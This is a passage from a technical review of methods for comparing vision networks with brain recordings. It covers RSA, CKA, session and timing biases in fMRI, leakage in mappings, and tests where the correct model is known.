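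Even with unlimited data, the mapping's flexibility would change what the score means. A sufficiently flexible mapping could start from the raw pixels and perform all the visual processing itself. Its success would be little evidence of what the layer has made explicit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that similarity depends strictly on the capacity of the mapping, so representations that look distinct under a rigid transformation may be identical under a more expressive one. A and B are an example. In tests where the correct model is known, flexible mappings can also give the highest score to a wrong model.

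Kernels are a more restrained way to include non-linear relations. Instead of dot products, non-linear CKA uses a function such as $k(x,x') = \exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\ell)$, which is 1 for identical responses and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length scale $\ell$. With $\ell = 4$, the non-linear CKA between A and B is 0.993, slightly higher than the linear version's 0.985, because the kernel implicitly adds products like $ab$ to both systems, so a relation that is not explicit in A still contributes to the score. Non-linear CKA is therefore unsuitable for detecting this difference, although it could suit someone who considers the difference unimportant. The choice of length scale also matters, because if $\ell$ is very small, every image is similar only to itself, and any two systems that give different responses to different images will have a score close to 1.

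Topological RSA, which Baihan Lin and Kriegeskorte proposed in 2024, passes each distance through a function that rises and then levels off, so that differences between small distances remain while all large distances become nearly equal. The score then depends mostly on which images are close neighbours and much less on how far apart the rest are. Williams shows that non-linear CKA is a form of the same method with centring added, since the kernel above applies this kind of function to the distances. The change makes no difference for the two dogs, because each RDM has only two values, and any function that keeps them apart and in order leaves the correlation at exactly 1. The researcher must also choose where the function levels off, and fitting that choice to the brain data requires a separate test set, as with any other flexible model.

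The simplest way to check whether one system makes something explicit that the other doesn't is to run a linear mapping in both directions. This separates A from B immediately and needs no extra flexibility. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* similarly concludes that testing one direction is not enough for stitching, a method that feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another, because the results often differ between the two directions. With brain data, the reverse direction means predicting network units from recorded responses. At the same Vision Sciences Society session, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar reported doing this with recordings from 288 sites in the visual cortex of two macaques. The two directions gave clearly different results in several kinds of network. The units that the neurons predicted best were also better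 than the worst-predicted ones at predicting how humans and monkeys performed at telling objects apart. A limitation of the reverse mapping is that a unit can be unpredictable either because the brain region lacks the information or because the electrodes or voxels failed to pick it up.

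## False similarity from scan timing and sessions

Most of the noise corrections described so far assume that the errors in responses to different images are independent. That assumption often fails in fMRI, because responses recorded a few seconds apart, in the same run or on the same day tend to resemble each other whatever the images show. Session-level bias is similarity that comes from when the responses were recorded rather than from what the volunteer saw. Ordinary noise mostly lowers an alignment score, but session-level bias can also raise it by adding a pattern to the brain RDM that a network's RDM may happen to match.

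### How timing gets into an RDM

Some of the causes lie with the volunteers, who fidget, breathe and get tired during a run. They also lie in a slightly different position at each visit, so a given voxel covers slightly different tissue. The scanner changes too. According to practicalfmri's *Shim and gradient heating effects* (2011), a post on an fMRI methods blog, scanning heats the metal parts that even out the magnetic field, which shifts the scanner's operating frequency. The drift was about a hundred times larger than in an idle scanner and was still growing after two hours of scanning. The scanner then took six hours to recover. It may therefore be in a different state for a volunteer scanned late in the day than for one scanned in the morning.

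To see what this does to distances, suppose that session $s$ adds its own pattern $o_s$, one number per voxel, to every response recorded in it. If two images appear in the same session, the added pattern cancels when we subtract one response from the other. If image $i$ appears in session $s$ and image $j$ in session $t$, the squared distance between their responses becomes

$$\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 + \lVert o_s - o_t\rVert^2 + 2\,(x_i-x_j)\cdot(o_s-o_t)$$

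where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the true responses. The last term averages to zero if the session patterns have nothing to do with the images. The middle term is never negative, and it is the same for every pair of images split between those two sessions. A Pearson correlation between RDMs would ignore a constant added to all the distances, but this one affects only some of them. Correlation distance has the same problem, since responses that share an added pattern correlate more strongly. The same algebra applies to runs within a session.

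Overlapping responses cause a different kind of bias. A blood response lasts 12 seconds or more, so it can overlap with the response to the next image. If the analysis attributes too much of the overlapping signal to one image, it attributes too little to the next. The errors in the two estimates are then related, even if the scanner noise is completely random.

### A structured matrix from pure noise

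Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, showed how large this effect can be by reanalysing an experiment in which 24 people saw a face and a house superimposed and judged one of them. Each of the task's 16 conditions could lead to only two others, so some conditions often came just before certain others. These transitions divided the conditions into three groups.

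When Cai and colleagues ran an ordinary RSA on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that is involved in decisions, the 16 response patterns formed clear groups that matched the three groups in the task. They then replaced the brain data with white noise, random numbers with no relation between time points or voxels, and kept the timing of the task. The resulting similarity matrix was nearly the same. On average, the noise matrix explained 84% of the variance between pairs of conditions in the real matrix, so the grouping alone does not show that the region represents the structure of the task.

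The explanation is in the regression that estimates the responses. Let $H$ be a table with one row per time point and one column per condition, which holds the blood response expected from each condition. If $\beta$ are the true responses and $\epsilon$ is the noise, then the estimated responses are

$$\hat\beta = \beta + (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top\epsilon$$

The regression turns unstructured noise into structured errors. If the noise has covariance $\Sigma$ over time, then the errors for different conditions have covariance

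$$B = (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top\,\Sigma\,H(H^\top H)^{-1}$$

For white noise, the covariance $B$ of the estimation errors is $(H^\top H)^{-1}$ times the noise variance, so apart from that scale it depends only on the timing of the task. For example, if the expected responses to two conditions overlap so much that their columns have a cosine of 0.5, the errors in their estimates correlate at −0.5. Two patterns estimated from noise alone will therefore be negatively correlated on average. The errors also raise the expected squared distance between conditions $i$ and $j$ by $B_{ii} + B_{jj} - 2B_{ij}$ per voxel, which differs from pair to pair unless the order of conditions is well balanced.

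Skipping the regression does not remove the false similarity. Cai and colleagues took scans of people at rest, pretended that the 16 conditions had occurred, and compared the raw signal six seconds after each imaginary event. Noise in fMRI changes slowly, so signals recorded close together in time are similar, and the same formula explained 51% of the variance in the resulting matrices. Shrinking the estimates towards zero also makes adjacent events look too similar, because each event's estimate then includes some of its neighbours' activity. The single-trial responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) are estimated with this kind of shrinkage.

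The bias from overlap is probably much smaller in NSD than in the decision task. NSD showed a photograph every four seconds, so each response overlaps noticeably with about three responses before it and three after it. A session's 750 trials make 280,875 pairs, and fewer than 1% of them are that close together. The decision task had only 120 pairs of conditions and a constrained order, and the brain region studied had a weak signal.

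### Fluctuations that brain regions share

Brain activity also fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the stimulus, and neighbouring regions tend to fluctuate together. In *Visual representations are dominated by intrinsic fluctuations correlated between areas*, Henriksson, Khaligh-Razavi and colleagues (2015) computed RDMs for several human visual areas from responses to natural images. The RDMs of two areas were very similar when they came from the same trials, but quite distinct when they came from separate trials, where the areas shared only their responses to the images. Fluctuations in the average activity of whole regions, which were correlated across the visual cortex, could explain the difference.

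In supplementary figures, Henriksson also arranged the RDMs for 140 stimuli in order of presentation, averaged over 25 runs and three people. Cai and colleagues cite this work as evidence that response patterns are more similar when they occur closer together in time. An RDM arranged by category, as most published ones are, would hide this trend because stimuli shown close together in time would be scattered across the matrix.

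A frozen network has no fluctuations to share with the brain, so using the same trials cannot directly inflate its score in this way. But it can inflate the similarity between brain areas, which researchers use to judge the network. If two visual areas resemble each other more than any network layer resembles either, the network may seem to lack something that both areas have, when part of their similarity comes from shared fluctuations. With separate trials, Henriksson and colleagues could distinguish the areas. A model built from simple edge filters explained the geometry of the early areas V1 to V3, and a division into animate and inanimate things explained the geometry of an object-responsive area.

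Timing can also create agreement between people. In NSD, the 1,000 shared photographs appeared at the same trial positions for all eight volunteers. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* points out that two people's RDMs could therefore agree because both were equally practised or tired when they saw a given photograph. This would also raise a noise ceiling based on the other volunteers, so a network would appear to fall further short of it. The study reduced the problem by comparing different viewings of each photograph across people, such as one person's first with another's second. Some shared timing may remain if photographs first seen close together also tended to reappear close together.

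### A false learning effect in touch cortex

Randomizing the order of images would avoid much of this bias, but studies of learning can't fully do so because they have to record responses before and after learning. *Temporal confounds emulate multivariate fMRI measures of perceptual learning* (Milne, Staeubli and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters using two-tone images, which are photographs blurred and then reduced to pure black and white. People often can't tell what such an image shows until they have seen the original photograph. In this experiment, seeing the photographs raised recognition from 34% to 91%.

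Earlier studies had reported that V1's response to a two-tone image becomes more like its response to the photograph once the person has seen the photograph. If so, knowledge would change even the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Milne and colleagues looked for this effect in 16 people, who each saw 20 images as two-tone images, then as photographs, then as two-tone images again. Each person completed one of four designs, which differed in how these three presentations were spread over the runs.

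| Design | When the three versions of an image appeared | People with the effect in V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Within | All in the same run | 3 of 4 |
| Mixed-within | First two-tone in one run, then photograph and second two-tone together in the next | 4 of 4 |
| Mixed-across | In three consecutive runs (five of the seven runs mixed two or three versions, always of different images) | 0 of 4 |
| Across | In three consecutive runs, each with only one version | 0 of 4 |

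The effect was very large in the mixed-within design, where the photograph shared a run with the second two-tone image but not the first. Yet the photographs improved recognition in all four designs. Milne and colleagues then repeated the analysis in the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and should not learn to recognize pictures. The same effect appeared there, again in all four people with the mixed-within design and in three of the four with the within design.

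To measure how much of the effect came from timing, Milne and colleagues calculated the similarity between different images that had appeared in the same runs as the matching ones. For example, the control for comparing a two-tone image of a dog with its original photograph would include comparing the two-tone image with a photograph of a car from the same run as the dog photograph. Any similarity between these two must come from something other than a shared image. These controls showed the same apparent learning effect. The researchers subtracted the average control similarity from each comparison, run by run.

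After this correction, the similarities in touch cortex fell to about zero and the learning effect disappeared. In V1, the effect disappeared in six of the seven people who had shown it. But V1 still carried information about the images. Its responses to the two viewings of a two-tone image were more similar to each other than either was to the response to the photograph, as expected of an area that responds to edges and contrast.

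The effect in the within design is harder to explain by runs alone, since all three versions were shown in one run. But the photographs were closer in time to the second two-tone images than to the first, because there was a 13-second rest only between the first two-tone images and the photographs. That difference in timing may have been enough to produce the effect, since activity patterns also drift within a run.

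With only four people per design, the study can't rule out a small real effect in V1. It also doesn't compare any artificial networks, and it measures bias only between runs of a single visit. The study is relevant to alignment scores because a timing artefact produced large and highly significant results in individual people, using a standard RSA and an ordinary scanner.

### What the bias does to a network's score

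The same thing can happen in a comparison with a network. Suppose a volunteer sees photographs of a dog and a cat in the first session and a car and a truck in the second. The true distance between the brain region's responses to any two photographs is 1, but the change of session adds 0.5 to the measured distance when the photographs come from different sessions. We compare the region with two networks. One sorts the photographs into animals and vehicles, and the other sorts them into daytime scenes (dog and car) and night scenes (cat and truck).

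| Pair | Measured brain distance | Animal–vehicle network | Day–night network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car, truck | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, car | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat, truck | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog, truck | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, car | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The animal–vehicle network has an RSA score of 1, although the brain region does not group animals together. The day–night network scores −0.5, as would a network that paired the dog with the truck. The scores would be the same if the addition were 0.01, because only the session makes the distances differ. With measurement noise, a small addition would matter less.

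There are three ways to divide four images into two pairs, so if we allocate the images to sessions at random, the network's categories match the sessions one time in three. The false score is 1 when they match and −0.5 when they don't, which gives an average of (1 − 0.5 − 0.5)/3 = 0. Random allocation removes the bias on average over many experiments, but not in any single experiment. Scanning more people will not help if they all see the images in the same sessions.

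The bias can also hide a real similarity. Suppose the region does separate animals from vehicles, and a change of category adds as much dissimilarity as a change of session. The volunteer sees the dog and car in one session and the cat and truck in the other. The animal–vehicle network is now the correct one, but it and the day–night network both score 0.5. If the session effect is twice as large as the category effect, the animal–vehicle network scores 0 and the day–night network scores 0.87.

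Larger image sets are much safer if the images are assigned to sessions at random. Take 20 animals and 20 vehicles, divided equally between two sessions, and again suppose that all true distances are equal. If 13 of the animals are in one session, the false score is only 0.07. An imbalance of at least this size occurs in about 11% of random allocations, and it could still change the order of two networks whose scores differ by a few hundredths. If 16 of the animals were in one session, the false score would be 0.34. This would hardly ever happen by chance, but it could easily happen if a laboratory scanned its images category by category.

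### Leakage in linear mappings

A linear mapping is also vulnerable, even though researchers test it on images left out of the fit. A voxel might not respond to images at all but have a higher signal in the second session than in the first. If all the animals are shown in the first session and all the vehicles in the second, a network unit that distinguishes animals from vehicles will predict this voxel's signal perfectly. It will also predict the signal for new animals and vehicles, as long as they come from the same two sessions. This is leakage, because something other than the images links the training data to the test data. If we tested the same mapping in two new sessions with the categories swapped, the correlation between the predicted and measured signals would be −1.

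This kind of leakage requires a link between image content and session. The network receives only the image, so if the images are shown in random order, its activations contain no information about the session and can predict the session's effect only by chance. Reverse mappings, from brain responses to network units, are more vulnerable to leakage because their input includes the session's effect. A decoder can use this effect, which indicates when a response was recorded, to predict the image's category.

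The best-known example comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp. *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (Spampinato et al., 2017) reported that a neural network could tell from EEG which of 40 categories of image a person was looking at, with an accuracy of about 83%. But all the images of a category had been shown together in one block, and both the training and test data included recordings from every block. *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (Li, Johansen et al., 2021) repeated the experiment with the categories mixed at random, and the method failed. The original network had apparently learned to recognize the block. The 2017 study had also used the EEG features to build an image classifier, and the 2021 study found that random codes worked at least as well.

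Repeated stimuli can cause leakage even when the order is random. If an EEG experiment shows 100 images ten times each, a researcher might train on nine repeats and test on the tenth. A layer with 4,096 activations gives the linear mapping more than enough weights to fit the average response to each image separately. The mapping would then predict the tenth repeat about as well as the noise allows, even if the activations were replaced with random numbers that stayed the same for each image. The usual NSD split avoids this by testing on photographs not used in training.

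### Drift over months in the Natural Scenes Dataset

NSD's volunteers were scanned repeatedly over a year, so the dataset can show how much responses change between sessions. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, fitted a separate model to each session to predict each V1 voxel's response from the orientations and spatial frequencies in that voxel's part of the photograph. They then tested each session's model on every other session.

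The model explained less variance when more sessions separated training from testing, and this decline was significant in all eight people. Worsening recordings did not cause it, because models tested on the next session did about as well late in the year as early on. The decline was absent when Roth and Merriam scored the predictions by correlation, which ignores a voxel's average response. It also disappeared when they subtracted each voxel's average within each session, whereas equalizing the variance made little difference. The drift was therefore mainly in each voxel's average response.

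Different voxels drifted in different directions, so the pattern across V1 changed as well. Roth and Merriam used the fitted models to simulate V1's response to 100 images in every session. The simulated response to a given image became less similar to the original over the months. But the RDMs they built separately for each session did not become less similar, because the pattern of distances between responses stayed much the same.

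They suggest that later brain areas could rely on these stable distances to keep perception stable. Possible causes of the drift include learning, random changes in neural activity, and volunteers becoming less alert as they got used to the scanner.

Session effects can still distort RDMs, despite this result. Roth and Merriam computed every distance between responses from the same session's model. Because they used correlations, a pattern added to the whole session would not cancel, but it would tend to shift all the distances in a similar way, which makes little difference when we correlate two RDMs. If an RDM mixed responses from different sessions, drift would add more distance between images seen months apart than between images seen a week apart. The stable RDMs also came from simulated responses, so they can only show stability in the properties that the model captures.

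### Corrections and their limits

In Roth and Merriam's data, the usual rescaling of voxels within each session removes most of the drift, but it works well only if every session contains a good mixture of images. Subtracting the session average from the dog and cat also removes whatever the two animals have in common. In the example with four equally different images, this halves the distances between sessions and leaves those within sessions unchanged. The animal–vehicle network's score changes from 1 to −1, and both scores are false. With $n$ equally different images per session, the distances between sessions shrink by a fraction $1/n$. This is only 0.13% for the 750 trials of an NSD session if every trial shows a different image.

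Rescaling by session also leaves differences between runs, such as those Milne and colleagues found. Researchers could rescale within each run instead. An NSD run has about 62 trials, so the distortion would still be below 2% if the images were well mixed. Neither method can correct for a change in head position that alters which neurons a voxel samples, because such a change affects the response to each image differently.

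A more thorough solution is to compare responses only within the same session. The two-route study did this when comparing brains with networks, computing an RSA score for each session and then averaging the scores. For a volunteer with 30,000 trials, this uses only about 2.5% of all possible pairs, but that is still 11 million. It also means working with single trials, which are noisier than averages over repeats. About 8% of the remaining pairs come from the same run, so they can still look too similar. The study also chose the best-matching layer separately for each session. This would tend to favour layers that happened to match a session's timing, so such matches might not average out completely.

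Cross-validated distances multiply the difference between two images in one session by the same difference in another. If both images appear in both sessions, the offset cancels within each session, before the multiplication. If the two images never share a session, each difference includes an offset, and the product is unbiased only if the offsets in the two measurements are unrelated. If a laboratory always scans animals in the first hour of the day and vehicles in the second, while the scanner warms up, the same offset occurs every day. Multiplying one day's difference by another's then squares the offset instead of cancelling it. Images that appear only once can't be cross-validated across sessions.

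Cai and colleagues tested a related method, cross-run RSA, which correlates the patterns from one run with those from another. This removes the bias from shared errors, but noise still inflates the variance of each pattern, so the correlations are too low. When the signal is weak, a condition can appear less similar to itself than to a different condition.

Cai and colleagues proposed Bayesian RSA, which searches directly for the similarity matrix that makes the recorded signal most probable, without first estimating the individual response patterns. It models the noise in each voxel separately and allows for fluctuations that voxels share. To test it, they took scans of resting people and added artificial responses with a known structure to about 4% of the voxels in a visual region. At the lowest signal strength, the similarity matrix from ordinary RSA had a correlation of −0.06 with the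 true one, which is what the bias alone would produce. Bayesian RSA outperformed all the other methods when the signal was weak, but cross-run RSA did best when it was strong.

Bayesian RSA still had a small bias, which did not disappear when Cai and colleagues simulated more people. They recommend checking on separate data whether the fitted model predicts better than one that assumes no response to the task. Computing time may also be an obstacle when comparing brain activity with networks. Fitting a single run with 16 conditions, which form 120 pairs, took about 12 minutes on 12 processors. The 907 photographs in Mehta and Bonner's RDMs form 410,871 pairs.

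Noise normalization, which rescales and recombines voxels so that their noise is equal and uncorrelated, does not remove the bias. In Cai and colleagues' simulations, it improved both ordinary and cross-run RSA, but the bias still dominated ordinary RSA in most cases. Milne and colleagues normalized their data from the start and still found the false learning effect. The similarity within runs was easier to see after normalization.

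If researchers know the schedule, they can also build an RDM from it, with 0 for pairs of images shown in the same session and 1 for pairs shown in different sessions, and remove its contribution statistically. In the four-image case where the correct and incorrect networks tied at 0.5, this raises the correct network's score to 1. But if each category was shown in its own session, removing the session effect also removes the category effect, and no analysis of the same data can separate the two.

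A control region can reveal a bias that the other corrections have missed. If a vision network has a positive score in touch cortex, timing is a likely reason. Button presses are another possible reason, because touch cortex responds to them and volunteers in NSD pressed a button on each trial. A score of zero in touch cortex doesn't rule out a timing bias in visual cortex, because the fluctuations that Henriksson and colleagues found there may not extend to touch cortex.

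Cai and colleagues' white-noise test has neither of these weaknesses, and researchers could easily apply it to networks. They would replace the scanner signal with random numbers, keep the real schedule of images, and run the whole analysis to get an alignment score. Any score consistently different from zero must come from the schedule and the analysis. The test would miss effects of head position and scanner heating because white noise doesn't contain them, but using recordings of resting people instead of random numbers could capture some of these effects. Cai and colleagues, Milne and colleagues, and Roth and Merriam did not test trained vision networks, so we can't use their figures to work out how much to adjust a published brain–network score.

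## Tests where the correct model is known

Nobody knows the correct model of the visual system, so when one network scores higher than others against brain data, we can't check whether it is actually the better model. Model recovery avoids this problem by treating a known network's responses as if they were brain data. Researchers compare these responses with those of several candidate networks, one of which is the same network or a close copy. If the alignment score is a good guide to the correct model, this candidate should score highest.

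Most model recovery tests are easier than a real comparison because they leave out scanner noise and include the correct model among the candidates. A method that cannot identify a network under these conditions deserves even less trust with a real brain. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the method could still fail when the data are noisy or the correct model is missing.

### Six networks in place of a brain

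*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) reported the first large test of this kind, which used six network architectures. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. CORnet-S is recurrent, meaning it feeds some of its outputs back in as inputs. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, which uses attention to combine information from distant parts of the image. MLP-Mixer-B/16 mixes information between patches of the image in a simpler way.

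Han and colleagues used each architecture in turn as the "brain". The matching candidate had the same architecture and training images but different random starting weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where it was an exact copy. The researchers showed the networks 3,200 images of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 units from each layer of the "brain", because real recordings cover only some of the neurons.

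With linear regression, the correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a different architecture scored higher. When ResNet18 was the "brain", for example, CORnet-S sometimes predicted it best. A researcher would have concluded that this "brain" had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks.

With centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correct architecture came first for every network tested, although some of the wrong ones were close behind. The margins were larger when the comparison included all the units. Regression may do worse here because it has more invariances than CKA and so may ignore some differences between architectures. Tests of behaviour provide similar evidence. At the 2025 CCN conference session *Representational Alignment*, Yiqing Bo and colleagues reported that CKA and Procrustes distance reflected differences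 in networks' behaviour better than linear prediction did.

The architectures were harder to tell apart with pictures of textures and noise than with synthetic objects or ordinary photographs, even for early layers. Part of the difference may be due to sample size, since there were only 135 texture and noise pictures and at least 3,000 images of each other kind. Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from monkey visual cortex, uses these same texture and noise pictures for the early areas V1 and V2.

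Han and colleagues then removed the correct architecture from the candidates, which is closer to the situation with a real brain, and asked only whether the scores could show which family the "brain" belonged to. The candidates were 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, and the "brains" were two other convolutional networks and a transformer. The scores of the two families overlapped in almost all layers. Across the three "brains", the families' average scores did not differ significantly in 15 layers with CKA and 10 with regression. Even where the averages differed, a researcher who tested only one network from each family could easily have ranked the families in the wrong order.

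High brain scores are also harder to interpret because AlexNet predicts recordings from monkey visual cortex about as well as it predicts another AlexNet with different starting weights, and sometimes slightly better. The comparison is rough, because the neurons are noisy and the network's units are not. But it suggests that AlexNet's brain score is already about as high as we would expect if the brain were an AlexNet, which it clearly is not. Small differences between networks at this level may therefore be weak evidence about which is closer to the brain, and on real recordings very different networks often score nearly the same.

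### Simulated people and the odd one out

Real responses to the same image vary, and Han and colleagues left this variation out. Avitan and Golan (2025) included it in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, but they simulated people's judgments instead of brain activity. They started from 4.5 million human judgments in the public THINGS dataset. In each trial, a person saw three photographs of objects and chose the odd one out.

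Avitan and Golan first fitted 20 vision networks to these judgments. For each network, they multiplied the activations of a late layer, $X$, by a fitted matrix $W$. The similarity $S$ of two images is the dot product of their transformed activations. The probability that image $a$ is the odd one out then depends on how similar the other two are:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

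The temperature $T$ sets how variable the choices are. Suppose a dog and a cat have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to a truck. The simulated person chooses the truck 79% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 58% of the time at a temperature of 2. Avitan and Golan set each network's temperature so that its most likely choice had an average probability of 67.8%, the rate at which a real person agreed with the majority of other people.

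Avitan and Golan then used each fitted network in turn to simulate a person's judgments of new sets of three images. For each of the 20 candidate networks, including the one that had produced the judgments, they fitted a new $W$ and tested the network's predictions on images left out of the fit. They ran 600 simulations for each dataset size.

With a few thousand training judgments, the correct network had the highest score in fewer than 20% of simulations, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. With 100,000 judgments, which is more typical of real experiments, it scored highest in fewer than half of simulations, and in fewer than 80% even with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, with a version of OpenAI's CLIP often scoring highest when another network had produced the data.

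Reducing every network to 500 principal components did not improve recovery, so the errors were not explained by some networks having more activations and therefore more weights to fit. Some errors were between networks of different types. In a larger set of 30 networks, the best-scoring candidate belonged to the correct family, convolutional or transformer, only 70% of the time.

A network can predict its own simulated judgments less accurately than another network does, because it has to learn $W$ again from a limited number of noisy choices and the other network may need less adjustment to make the same predictions. Avitan and Golan found that fitting the networks to human judgments made their geometries much more alike. Networks whose geometry had changed most were harder to recover, and their judgments were easier for others to predict. This is probably because the fit penalizes large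 changes to the relations between a network's original activations, which gives an advantage to networks that resembled people from the start, as CLIP did.

Networks were also harder to recover if their fitted responses varied along many dimensions. Avitan and Golan measured this with effective dimensionality, which is $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ for principal components with variances $\lambda_i$. It is 2 for two components with equal variance and about 1.2 if one has 90% of the variance and the other 10%. These are statistical associations across 20 networks, so they can't establish exactly what causes the errors.

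Without fitting, the networks predicted an average of 43% of the real human choices, compared with 33% for guessing. Fitting $W$ raised the average to 55% but narrowed the gap between the best and worst networks from 17 percentage points to 9. When Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with more restricted versions of $W$, or without it, model recovery improved but predictions became less accurate. They call this a trade-off between predictive accuracy and identifiability.

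All of these results are about behaviour. A judgment is a single choice among three images, whereas a scan gives thousands of continuous measurements per image. Avitan and Golan say their simulations can't show how large the trade-off is in brain data.

### Simulated scans and real brain regions

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, simulated data closer to fMRI, generating responses in 121 voxels from 20 features, ten of which affected the voxels. A rival model had the same features except that new random values replaced one of those ten. They tested how often the correct model would score higher than the rival, where guessing would give 50%.

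Fitting weights to the features before computing an RSA score raised the scores of both models. With 200 images and little noise, the correct model's score rose from 0.367 to 0.616 and the rival's from 0.333 to 0.585, so the gap between them hardly changed. With more noise, fitting the weights lowered the share of correct choices from 75.0% to 72.2%. When the noise was also correlated between neighbouring voxels, the share fell from 72.8% to 67.6%. These drops were smaller than in the behavioural simulations, but those had 20 candidates instead of two, so we can't compare the figures directly.

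Regression sometimes did better than RSA without fitted weights. In a simpler simulation with one response per image, Gao and colleagues increased the correlations among features that had no effect on the response. RSA's accuracy in choosing the correct model fell from 91.6% to 76.1%, while regression, which can give irrelevant features little weight, stayed at about 94%.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* reports the most favourable results for RSA. Schütt and colleagues tested whether RSA could identify which layer of AlexNet had produced simulated scans. Each simulated voxel averaged the activity of nearby units. The researchers then added a slow blood response and noise, and estimated the responses to each image as they would for a real scan. A wrong layer scored significantly higher than the correct one in about 1.5% of comparisons. With an improved estimate of the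 uncertainty, this happened in 0.3% of simulations.

This was an easier problem than Han and colleagues' in one respect, because the correct candidate had exactly the same weights as the network that produced the data. The error rates also leave out cases where a wrong layer came first by a margin too small to be significant. The correct layer scored highest when the researchers fitted the amount of averaging within voxels to the data, but a wrong layer systematically scored highest when they ignored the averaging. Some flexibility in the analysis can therefore help identify the correct model if it corrects for a real feature of the measurements.

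Schütt and colleagues also tested RSA on real recordings, using brain regions in place of competing models. They took scans of five people who had each seen 50 images 35 times, drew smaller datasets from them, and varied the noise. They then tried to identify which visual area each dataset came from by comparing its RDM with the average RDM of every area. They could distinguish the areas with at least 30 images and 16 runs. They could also distinguish six visual areas in mice using recordings of individual neurons.

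These tests included real brain signals and realistic noise, and the RSA used no fitted weights. However, the average RDMs for the human areas came from the full dataset, which included the smaller samples, and this overlap would make the correct area somewhat easier to identify. Visual areas may also differ from each other more than two networks trained on the same photographs do.

### Mappings that work between animals

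Avitan and Golan's trade-off suggests using a stricter mapping, but doesn't determine how strict it should be. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose setting the strictness by comparing real animals. Two mice have the same kind of visual system but different individual neurons, so a good mapping should be just flexible enough to predict one mouse's responses from another's. Thobani and colleagues define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between animals as accurately as possible. If a network is a good model, functions from this class should also map its responses to an animal's and back.

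They first looked for these functions in a simulated population of networks that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training images. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function, in this case softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$. Softplus is close to zero for very negative sums and nearly equal to the sum for large positive ones. Linear regression predicted the sums well from one network to another but was much less accurate for the outputs of the activation function in the middle layers.

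Suppose, for example, that the weighted sum in a unit of one network is always the negative of the weighted sum in a unit of another network.

| Sum in first unit | Output of first unit | Sum in second unit | Output of second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.05 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1.31 | −1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 3.05 | −3 | 0.05 |

No linear mapping predicts the outputs exactly, because they lie on a curve while the sums lie on a straight line. Thobani and colleagues therefore reversed the activation function, fitted a linear mapping, and applied the function again. This method was more accurate than linear regression and about as accurate as a seven-layer neural network trained to do the mapping.

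The new mapping was also better at telling layers apart. The score for this was $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same layer in different networks and $b$ is the average dissimilarity between responses from different layers. In a made-up example, a very strict mapping that fails to match even equivalent layers might give $a=0.7$ and $b=0.8$, and score only 0.13. A very flexible one that matches everything might give $a=0.10$ and $b=0.15$, and score 0.33. A mapping between these extremes, with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.5$, would score 0.6. In the simulations, a strict method that matched individual units did poorly, and the seven-layer network did worse than the mapping based on the activation function.

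In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of this mapping again predicted responses between animals better than linear regression did. This suggests that a non-linear activation function, which ordinary regression ignores, also affects how the responses of real brains relate to each other. The result does not identify the function, because the mapping only approximated it. In human fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), correcting for the activation function gave no noticeable improvement. Thobani and colleagues suggest that fMRI may be too coarse to show the effect. Ordinary ridge regression was the best mapping they tried on these data, but they recommend using it in both directions, because predicting network activations from brain responses separated some networks that predicting brain responses from network activations did not.

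Thobani and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting responses and identifying mechanisms. Their results show that a more flexible mapping can improve both, as long as real animals need the extra flexibility. This doesn't contradict Avitan and Golan, who tested whether a method could find the correct network among 20 different ones. In the simulated population, Thobani and colleagues tested whether a method could match layers between copies of one architecture. They did not run Avitan and Golan's harder test, so we don't know how often their mapping would identify the correct architecture.

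### Noise and missing models

Noise affects the ranking of models, and it also means that researchers have to estimate a noise ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) finds that each of the main estimation methods relies on assumptions that can fail. If a voxel's true ceiling is 50% of the variance but the estimate is 40%, a model that explains 40% will look perfect. Dividing every model's score for that voxel by the same wrong ceiling would not change the models' order, but it could hide explainable variance that all of them miss.

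The simulations also leave out session-level bias, because none of them imitates an experiment that shows different images in different sessions. This bias could make the NSD volunteers' responses easier to predict from each other, since all the volunteers saw the shared photographs on the same schedule.

In a real study, none of the candidates is likely to be a correct model of the brain. Avitan and Golan therefore describe recovering the correct model from a fixed set of candidates as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable comparison. When the correct model is missing, the candidate that is most similar in the respects the method measures scores highest, but its mechanism may not be the most similar. Han and colleagues came closest to this situation when they compared convolutional networks with transformers, and even noiseless data often failed to separate the two families.

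## Networks trained to separate similarity from computation
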